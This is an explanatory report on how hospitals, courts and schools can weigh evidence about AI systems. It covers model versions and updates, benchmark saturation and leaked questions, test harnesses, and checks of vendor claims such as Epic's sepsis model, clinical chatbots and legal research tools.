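# How hospitals, courts and schools can keep up with the evidence on what AI can do

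## What hospitals, courts and schools have to judge

Hospitals, courts and schools now encounter artificial intelligence (AI) in their ordinary work. Software drafts letters sent to patients after they go home, judges' staff put legal questions to chatbots, and companies sell tutoring programs to school districts. The person who has to decide how far to trust these systems is usually a doctor, a judge or a superintendent with no training in AI. Such bodies can be called *non-expert institutions* because they must judge AI systems in their work but do not develop or research them. The systems change every few months, often under the same name, so a judgement that was sound in spring may not apply to the version staff are using by autumn.

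### Three decisions

When a patient goes home, a hospital doctor writes a discharge summary to tell the next doctor what the hospital found, what it did and what should happen now. Late or incomplete summaries raise the risk of medication errors and avoidable readmissions, and writing them takes up doctors' time. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, offers a tool that drafts the main part of the summary from the notes in the patient's record. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested it on 292 discharges from one week of April 2025 at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. Two clinicians scored each machine-written summary and the doctor's own version without knowing which was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both. However, the machine-written summaries were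 shorter and less complete. Twenty of them scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, most often because they left out the course of the illness or the plan for managing it. The clinicians noticed no invented facts, but they could have missed plausible ones because they did not have the full record to check against. With these results, a hospital has to decide whether to use the tool, in which departments, and how closely doctors must check the drafts.

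Courts have to judge what AI can do partly because their own staff use it. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew opinions that their staff had used AI to draft. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, one opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations, and the other referred to parties and declarations that did not exist. In a letter printed by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), one of the judges explained that an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review.

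Courts also have to judge evidence that comes from AI. US federal rules require an expert witness to show that his or her methods are reliable, including any AI the expert relies on, but they leave a gap when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. The committee drafted Rule 707 to address the problem, but in May 2026 it put the draft aside for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more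 than three years. Until one does, each judge has to decide how to handle such testimony.

A school district usually has to decide whether to buy a product. Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026) reports that Sumner County Schools in Tennessee tried Coursemojo because its middle-school reading scores had stopped rising. The program, which is similar to an AI tutor, gives pupils immediate feedback in reading lessons and shows the teacher where they are struggling. The first trial lasted five days in a single sixth-grade classroom, the second covered half of the district's sixth-grade classrooms, and Sumner has kept the tool. The article gives no reading scores from either trial. Five days would be too short to change them, but long enough to find out whether eleven-year-olds can use the program at all.

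### Models, products and versions

In these examples, "AI" refers to at least two different things. A *model* turns an input into an output. The models here are mostly large language models, which a developer trains on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to requests. A *product* is what an institution buys or uses. It combines one or more models with the written instructions that steer them (the prompt), the data they can access, and the screens people use to work with them. In Groningen, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's cloud, and the product was Epic's. Epic chose and maintained the model and wrote the prompt, which is a trade secret, and the hospital could change none of this.

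A *version* is one fixed state of a model or product, and an *update* is the move from one version to the next. An update may bring in a new model or only change the prompt around the old one, and either can change what the user gets. OpenAI calls its fixed model versions snapshots and puts a date in their names, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07. Most people use shorter names, which OpenAI can switch from one snapshot to another. In November 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo referred to a snapshot from June of that year. According to OpenAI documentation that a user copied into the forum post *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), from 11 December the name would refer to a newer one. Software using that name would then get a different model without the customer changing anything.

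OpenAI said in a 2023 statement, quoted in another forum post, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, that most of its measures improve with a new release but some tasks may get worse. For that reason it lets customers pin a dated snapshot, which they can use until OpenAI retires it. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its date, and OpenAI recommends gpt-5.6-sol as the replacement. That model came out in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and by 17 November OpenAI was already listing GPT-6.2. The notices go to OpenAI's own customers. Hospitals and schools often get the model through a vendor instead, and they learn of the change only if the vendor tells them.

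Product names such as "ChatGPT" or "Copilot" are vaguer still, because they can refer to different models in different months, or for different subscribers in the same month. Researchers often don't specify the exact model either. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 pieces of research, found that only 7 identified the model they had tested by a dated snapshot or something comparably precise.

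### Capability, competence in use and benefit

Even when the version is settled, "Does it work?" can mean three different things, and one experiment on medical advice separates them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had doctors write ten short scenarios in which someone falls ill at home and must decide whether to seek help. The researchers then tested three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, both on their own and with people using them.

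*Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.

*Competence in use* is how well a given product does a given task with its real users in its real setting. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned most of them to work through the scenarios with one of the same three models. These participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Part of the reason is that people left out information the model needed from their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Across the whole study, people also often failed to take up the model's correct suggestions. The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill, so the figure only approximates competence in use, but it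 is a much closer approximation than the models' score when working alone.

*Benefit* is whether people end up better off with the product than without it. Measuring it requires a comparison group. Here, that group was the remaining participants, who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or what they already knew. Although the models had the relevant knowledge, the people with chatbots did worse than the comparison group at naming a relevant condition, and about equally well at choosing what to do.

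The Groningen study is closer to a test of capability than its hospital setting suggests. The researchers switched off editing to judge the drafts as the model wrote them, but in live use doctors must review and correct each draft before it counts. Results in live use might be better, since a doctor can restore a missing drug, or worse, since a tired doctor may approve a draft without checking it carefully. Benefit would mean time saved or fewer patients harmed. Mehri and colleagues could not measure time because the record system did not yet log it, but they cite a study in emergency medicine in which clinicians who edited AI drafts spent substantially less time on their notes. Sumner County's goal of higher reading scores is also a benefit, and a product could be excellent at explaining a text to an adult tester and still not achieve it.

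A judgement is therefore usable only if it specifies the product and its version, the task, the setting and the date. "AI can write discharge summaries" specifies none of these properly. Stated in full, the Groningen result is roughly that in April 2025 Epic's drafting tool, using GPT-4o and Epic's own prompt, wrote the hospital-course section of Dutch discharge letters at one academic hospital about as well overall as the doctors did. Its drafts, which nobody edited, had more omissions. With these details, a clinic that works in English, or whose vendor has since changed the model, can see which part of the result doesn't fit its own case. The draft note to Rule 707 similarly tells judges to consider whether a system "has been validated in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand."

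### Two ways to be wrong

An institution can trust a system too much or too little, and the material that reaches it pushes in both directions.

The pressure to trust AI products too much comes mainly from sellers, who know their product far better than the buyer does and want to show it at its best. They typically demonstrate what it can do and let the buyer assume the rest. Leslie Eaves, who co-led an AI commission for a consortium of Southern US states, told Stateline that toolmakers will "say it's the biggest and best in everything." Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from a company called AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder now faces fraud charges. The usual reviews might not catch a weak product, because they deal mostly with privacy, security and contract law, and a program can pass them all without teaching students anything.

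Old studies can mislead in the other direction, because a reader who takes one as a report on today's systems may go on believing that AI cannot do things it now does routinely. When the experiment by Bean and colleagues appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. Such delays are typical. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) puts the median gap between a model's release and the publication of a study testing it at 474 days.

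It would be just as hasty to throw the study out. The problem in that experiment was the exchange between person and machine, not the models' medical knowledge, so a successor that knows more medicine would not by itself fix it. It is quite plausible that a newer model would be better at drawing out the symptom that a worried person forgets to mention, but finding out takes a new test with people. Favourable results can go out of date too, since the Groningen scores are for GPT-4o and do not automatically apply to whatever model Epic uses next.

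The people who make these decisions rarely suffer most of the harm from a wrong one. If a hospital trusts its drafting tool too much, the harm falls on the patient whose summary omits a drug and on the family doctor who acts on that summary. If the hospital is too wary, its doctors keep typing summaries themselves and some keep arriving late, which also harms patients but is harder to see.

In court, too much trust in AI evidence harms litigants, especially criminal defendants, who can cross-examine a human expert but not a program. Too much suspicion hurts a party who has sound AI evidence but can't afford an expert to vouch for it. Some commenters on Rule 707 similarly objected that always requiring an expert would be needlessly strict when unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable.

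In schools, pupils can be harmed whether a district allows a bad AI tool or bans a good one. Stateline mentions a middle-school teacher who noticed, while trying out an AI tool, that it was unfairly penalising pupils still learning English. Los Angeles is barring every student from AI tools for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews its policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). The ban may prove prudent. Parents elsewhere are pressing for similar limits and complain that the benefits to learning are unclear (Keierleber, *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*). But if some of these tools do teach well, a ban does the most harm to children whose families cannot pay for one at home.

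Several kinds of evidence can help an institution avoid these errors. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, allow quick comparisons between systems. Vendors make claims about their own products, and researchers publish studies in journals and as preprints. Independent evaluators are organisations that test AI systems without developing or selling them. In red-team exchanges, organisations test each other's systems or share the failures they find. Living evidence reviews gather the published studies on a question and update the answer on a stated schedule. An institution can also test a product on its own cases, before adopting it and at intervals afterwards.

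## Benchmark scores and saturation

Developers usually publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model, so these are often the first evidence a buyer sees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model announcement from September 2026, reported scores of 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 99.9% on a set of puzzle games. To interpret these scores, a reader needs to know how many problems there were, who held the answers and what software the model was running in.

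### How a benchmark is built and scored

The mathematics benchmark is FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI runs. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one would take a specialist several hours. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run computer code, using up to a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The score is the percentage of problems answered correctly. Epoch has published twelve of the 338 problems and keeps the rest private. The hardest group, Tier 4, has 43 problems.

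This works because each problem has one answer that a computer can check. Medical exam questions are also easy to mark, since they are multiple choice. Free text is harder to mark. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, consists of 5,000 simulated health conversations, and 262 doctors developed the criteria for a good reply. A second model marks the replies against those criteria, so its mistakes also affect the score.

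### Scores at the ceiling

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when leading systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. For example, in ARC Prize's *Results*, five models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in October and November 2026 all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's oldest puzzle test.

Small differences between scores near the ceiling mean little. Suppose one model gets 97% on a test of 500 questions and another gets 98%, a gap of five questions. The 500 questions are only a sample of those the test's makers could have written, and a different sample would give slightly different scores. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For the difference between these two scores, it is the square root of (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.02) ÷ 500, or about one percentage point. The gap is about as large as the standard error,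 so a buyer should treat the two models as tied.

Telling the two models apart would take roughly 3,800 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point gap, with a 5% risk of seeing a gap where there is none. That figure assumes the models answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, and the weaker model misses everything the stronger one misses, about 800 would be enough. Some benchmarks are much smaller, such as the medical benchmark JAMA Clinical Challenge, which has 308 questions.

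Models also vary from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the 48 private problems then in the tier. It solved six in each run and eight different problems across the two.

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from very hard to saturated in fourteen months. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by June 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded to 98%. Two of the 43 problems are public, so this score is consistent with solving 40 of the other 41, which would leave a better model only one more problem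 to solve. If a hospital takes a year to choose a product, a test that nearly every system failed at the start could be unable to distinguish the best systems by the end.

### Errors in the answer key

Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the highest score a system can get by answering correctly. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect system will score about 97%, because its correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. A score well above 97% would be suspicious, because the system may have had access to the key.

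In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. If every flag was right, a perfect system could not have scored much above two thirds. In June, after human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, but all their scores rose, so the original benchmark had understated their ability.

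The 5% and 97.6% scores on Tier 4 therefore come from slightly different tests. The correction accounts for only part of the rise, because it affected 19 of the tier's 50 problems.

### Leaked questions

Developers take much of their training text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. When test items get into a model's training data, researchers call it *contamination*. The model may then recall answers that it appears to work out, which it can't do for a hospital's own patients. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation both to real improvement and to benchmarks that have probably ended up in training data.

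Researchers can leak benchmark questions by pasting them into a chatbot. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found 255 studies of ChatGPT had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year.

The main defence is to keep the questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores only on puzzles that it has not published. FrontierMath is mostly private too, but OpenAI paid for it and got the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems that Tier 4 had before the correction. Epoch held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20. On the easier tiers, it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, 52% against 42%. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This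 comparison gives no sign of leakage on Tier 4, although with so few problems it could easily miss a small effect.

### One model, two scores

The puzzle games in OpenAI's announcement are ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the ARC Prize tests. The model gets no rules or stated goal, so it has to work out each game by playing it. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. At the launch in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

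GPT-5.6 Sol did better in July but still scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, as it does in ChatGPT, the score on the games that ARC Prize has made public rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

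OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found the same pattern when it ran GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's own way of managing memory. The scores also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting tested.

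Researchers use *elicitation* to mean the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and surrounding software (the harness) that a tester uses to get a model to perform a task. Different elicitation can change a model's score, and even which model ranks first. According to *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the year's results (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the adapted one in November. In the table below, the standard scores come from Faisal and the highest scores from ARC Prize.

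| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Anthropic's model leads by eleven points with one harness, and OpenAI's leads by two with the other. Neither result is definitive. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because giving every developer's model the same plain interface makes the comparison fair. The adapted harness is closer to what customers get from the developer's own products. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

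On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in about two months, and that gain came from the model. A different harness then raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Comparing Sol's 7.8% directly with Astra's 99.9% therefore credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the opposite mistake in its headline by crediting only the harness.

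The product that a hospital or school buys has its own harness, so neither published score will apply to it exactly, and a clinical product may do better or worse than the general model it is built on. An institution can ask the vendor which model the product uses, at what reasoning setting and with what tools. Research papers often omit these details. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models reported whether the testers had reasoning switched on.

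### From test questions to real work

A benchmark with a correct answer key, secret questions and sensible settings may still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, who led the experiment on medical advice from chatbots, also led a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. As Gringras and Salahshoor describe it, the review examined whether each benchmark is a valid measure of what it is said to test. One of the 445 was HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that developers have widely used to measure coding ability. Programmers also have to find faults in large bodies of other people's code, which the exercises don't test. The review ended with eight recommendations for designing better benchmarks.

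Medicine has the best-documented version of the problem. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covered 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025. Of these, 21 (54%) tested knowledge, mostly with exam questions, 15 (38%) tested something closer to practice, such as diagnosing a complex case or handling a conversation, and three mixed the two. Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. The review concluded that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness and that letting AI work without human oversight was not yet justifiable.

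The conclusion about exam scores is sound, but the two ranges alone don't prove it. A lower score may only mean a harder test. For example, models once scored 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which is pure mathematics and far from any practice. The practice scores also use different units. DiagnosisArena's 45.8% is the share of cases diagnosed correctly, while HealthBench's 60% is the share of points that doctors assigned to a good reply. The HealthBench score therefore doesn't mean that 40% of patients got bad advice.

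The review cites better evidence in passing. Models made the right diagnosis 82% of the time when researchers gave them complete written cases, but only 62.7% of the time when they had to get the facts through a conversation with a patient. The medical knowledge needed was much the same, and the difference was having to ask for the facts. This fits Bean's experiment, in which people left out information that the chatbot needed. The review also cites a count of 761 evaluation studies, only 5% of which used data from real patients.

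These medical scores are for models available by August 2025. FrontierMath scores rose over the following year, so a hospital should not assume that 60% on HealthBench is still the state of the art. The difference between an exam and a consultation is likely to remain after these scores are out of date.

In law, the way a test is scored can matter as much as its content. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, scores one test of legal work by its "Hallucination-Gated All-Pass Rate", the share of pieces of work that meet every requirement and contain nothing invented. Such rules produce much lower scores than averages do. If a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time, independently, its average is 95%, but it meets all ten in only about 60% of its attempts. For a court the strict rule is better, since a single fake quotation is enough to make a judge withdraw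 an opinion. A court comparing two legal scores should first check that both use the same rule.

The gap between test and task is even wider for schools. A model can score very well on school mathematics and still be a poor tutor, because tutoring means finding out what a child has misunderstood and giving a hint without giving away the answer. A benchmark can score the quality of a hint, but measuring whether the child learned anything takes real pupils and some weeks. When a vendor quotes a score to a school district, the district should first find out whether the system was tested on answering questions or on teaching someone to answer them.

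The strongest AI model in one technical field may not be the strongest in another. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability in September 2026 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of software engineering. Neither index gives a hospital much evidence of how well a model handles discharge summaries.

### What a saturated score still shows

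A saturated test can still be useful. If several models score 98% on a benchmark of medical knowledge, and the questions haven't leaked, the models probably won't fail for lack of textbook knowledge, so a hospital can focus on checking for omissions and on how doctors use the models' drafts.

A test that is saturated for the best models may still separate the cheaper ones, and vendors have a reason to build products on cheap models. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic released in October 2026, at 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. It lists Anthropic's larger Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may account for part of that gap, but hardly all of it. A vendor that describes its product as "built on Claude" could be using either model. If the vendor will name the model, an old benchmark is a quick way to find out that it is a weak one.

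Saturated tests can also detect a decline. A model whose score falls from 98% to 90% after an update has very likely got worse at something.

### Harder and private tests

Test makers respond to saturation by writing harder tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the old design is obsolete. That design used text-only questions that are easy to mark and that human experts can answer in a few hours. The paper suggests dropping at least one of these features. Epoch's staff tried a test with pictures, in which they showed models the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and its manual, and asked at which step each part is first used. In May 2026 the best models got about 40% right.

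Another way is to set problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Since nobody knew the answers in August 2026, no model trained before then could have learned them. Epoch tried five models, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It solved two. The test is far from saturated, but it is expensive. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, and further attempts with bigger budgets brought its total to five problems and the bill to over $220,000. Running a model on ARC-AGI-3 can cost about as much as Astra's first run, and building that test required trying its games on about 500 members of the public.

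Institutions need harder tests of their own kinds of work, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement. Harder mathematics tests do little for a hospital. Epoch suggests evaluating AI in the ways professionals already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' papers. Epoch thinks the same approach could work in law, for instance by testing whether an AI system can publish a law review article.

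Keeping test questions secret also has drawbacks. A court that can't see the questions can't tell whether they resemble its cases, and has to rely on the test's maker or an independent evaluator, whoever holds them. Outsiders also can't help find mistakes. Nearly all of FrontierMath's problems were private, and the faults in 42% of them remained until Epoch checked the problems itself. A sensible compromise is to publish a few sample questions, as Epoch and ARC Prize do, so that a clinician or teacher can judge in an hour whether the test is relevant to their work.

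## Vendor claims and independent tests of them

Benchmarks mostly test models, but hospitals and courts buy products, and the first figures they see for a product usually come from the company selling it. Researchers and regulators have checked some of these figures and found a few badly wrong. Others were accurate but could still mislead a buyer, because the company had counted errors in a flattering way, chosen favorable cases or tested a version the buyer would not get.

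### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the records company behind the Groningen drafting tool, released a model that gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. Epic put the model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) at 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

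Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients in a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They got an AUROC of 0.63, and at a threshold within Epic's recommended range the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A later study by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggests why these figures differed from Epic's. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and its developers had measured its accuracy against nonclinical records of who had sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by picking up that suspicion without helping the doctor.

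Epic's second version, released in November 2022, replaced the fixed formula with a larger model built from decision trees. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also tune it on their own past patients. Epic staff told the researchers in a video meeting that the new version scored 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. That claim held up when Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They got 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site.

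That confirmation was published more than three years after the release. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the new version and more than 100 organisations still using the old one. The 2021 criticism still applies to the second group.

Even a correct AUROC omits much of what a ward needs to know. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients flagged developed sepsis. Sepsis is rare, so even a small error rate among patients without it produces many false alarms. The researchers also excluded patients who became septic in the first hour without having had a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if there is no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

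In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned new version of the sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The results depended heavily on whether they counted stays or predictions. When they counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they counted each prediction separately, as the model updated its scores through the stay, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

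The first method makes the model look better than the second does, for two reasons. It ignores false alarms that patients with sepsis set off well before they fell ill. Patients without sepsis also usually went home within hours, which left the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. The first figure may be reasonable for a hospital that uses the score once, to put patients on a watch list, but the second is closer to what a nurse who has to answer every alert experiences. Tuning may help, since Wong and colleagues' four sites had tuned the model and got 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction, although over a longer window.

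### Chatbots for doctors

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, and by the company's estimate about 40% of US physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI is a similar tool. Companies market such tools as better for doctors than general models. In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared the two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the general models performed better.

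TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on 500 exam-style questions, Claude 90.2% and the clinical tool OpenEvidence 89.6%. On 500 HealthBench conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen these questions in training. The researchers then collected 100 real questions from doctors and had 12 clinicians grade the answers blind, and the general models still did better on most questions.

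OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. As Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), the company said that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests properly. The team submitted the paper in December 2025, and it appeared six months later.

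Four days after publication, OpenEvidence began emailing 12,000 doctors to recruit them for another comparison. In Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 doctors, only 1.2% of those contacted, compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. This time OpenEvidence won on all five measures, against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. None of the authors works for the company, but it helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors.

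The most likely reason for the disagreement is the choice of questions. Oermann's real questions came from a hospital's own ChatGPT service and Feng's came from OpenEvidence, so each kind of tool won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. But the two teams also disagreed on HealthBench, whose questions came from neither service. Oermann's team had three AI models grade those answers, while Feng's had doctors pick the better of two. AI grading alone can't explain the reversal, because AI graders also usually put OpenEvidence first when Feng's team tried them on its own pairs of answers. The tools' versions had also changed between the studies. OpenEvidence doesn't number its versions, so Feng's team could record only the date.

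A "better" rating is also a weaker result than it sounds. Doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and saw no difference in about 40%. These comparisons don't show how often either tool's answers were wrong, and neither study followed any patients. A hospital can conclude that both kinds of tool answer many medical questions well. To choose between them, it should check which study's questions are more like those its doctors ask.

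### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools knew that lawyers had been caught citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its CoCounsel "does not make up facts", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". In this method, called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a model, which uses them to write an answer.

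Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to these tools between March and May 2024, within months of some of the claims. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or falsely said a source supported it. The last column below divides their rounded figures by the number of questions each tool gave a substantive answer to, whether right or wrong.

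| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, of all questions | Hallucinated, of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI when the count includes every question, mostly because Ask Practical Law AI rarely gives a full answer.

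LexisNexis's slogan could be true of all these answers, since it covers only whether the links lead to real documents. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cites an example in which Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and linked to the case that had overruled it. This can be worse for a judge's clerk than an invented case, which a quick search would expose.

The first version of the study also tested the wrong product for one vendor's claim. It quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's "nearly zero" claim about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research but tested Ask Practical Law AI, as LawSites (2024) pointed out. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research. After the criticism, the company granted access, and the researchers added the product to the study. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third of the questions, about twice as often as Ask Practical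 Law AI, but it also answered about twice as many accurately.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely ask. The objection to the questions is fair in principle, but the tools did best on the oddest ones, which were built on a false premise, and worse on those closest to lawyers' daily work. The company did not release its questions or grading rules, so nobody outside can check the 90% figure.

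LexisNexis advertised the study as showing that its tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters's product. This was correct for Ask Practical Law AI, but the ratio was about one and a half for Westlaw's main research tool.

An accuracy rate also depends on whether the company counts statements or whole answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested research systems on questions about European data protection law. For their best system, which used GPT-5, 1.5% of statements were unsupported or false, but 20.1% of answers included at least one such statement, because the average answer contained about 18 statements. A vendor could truthfully advertise such a tool as "98.5% accurate" even though about one in five of its answers had a fault.

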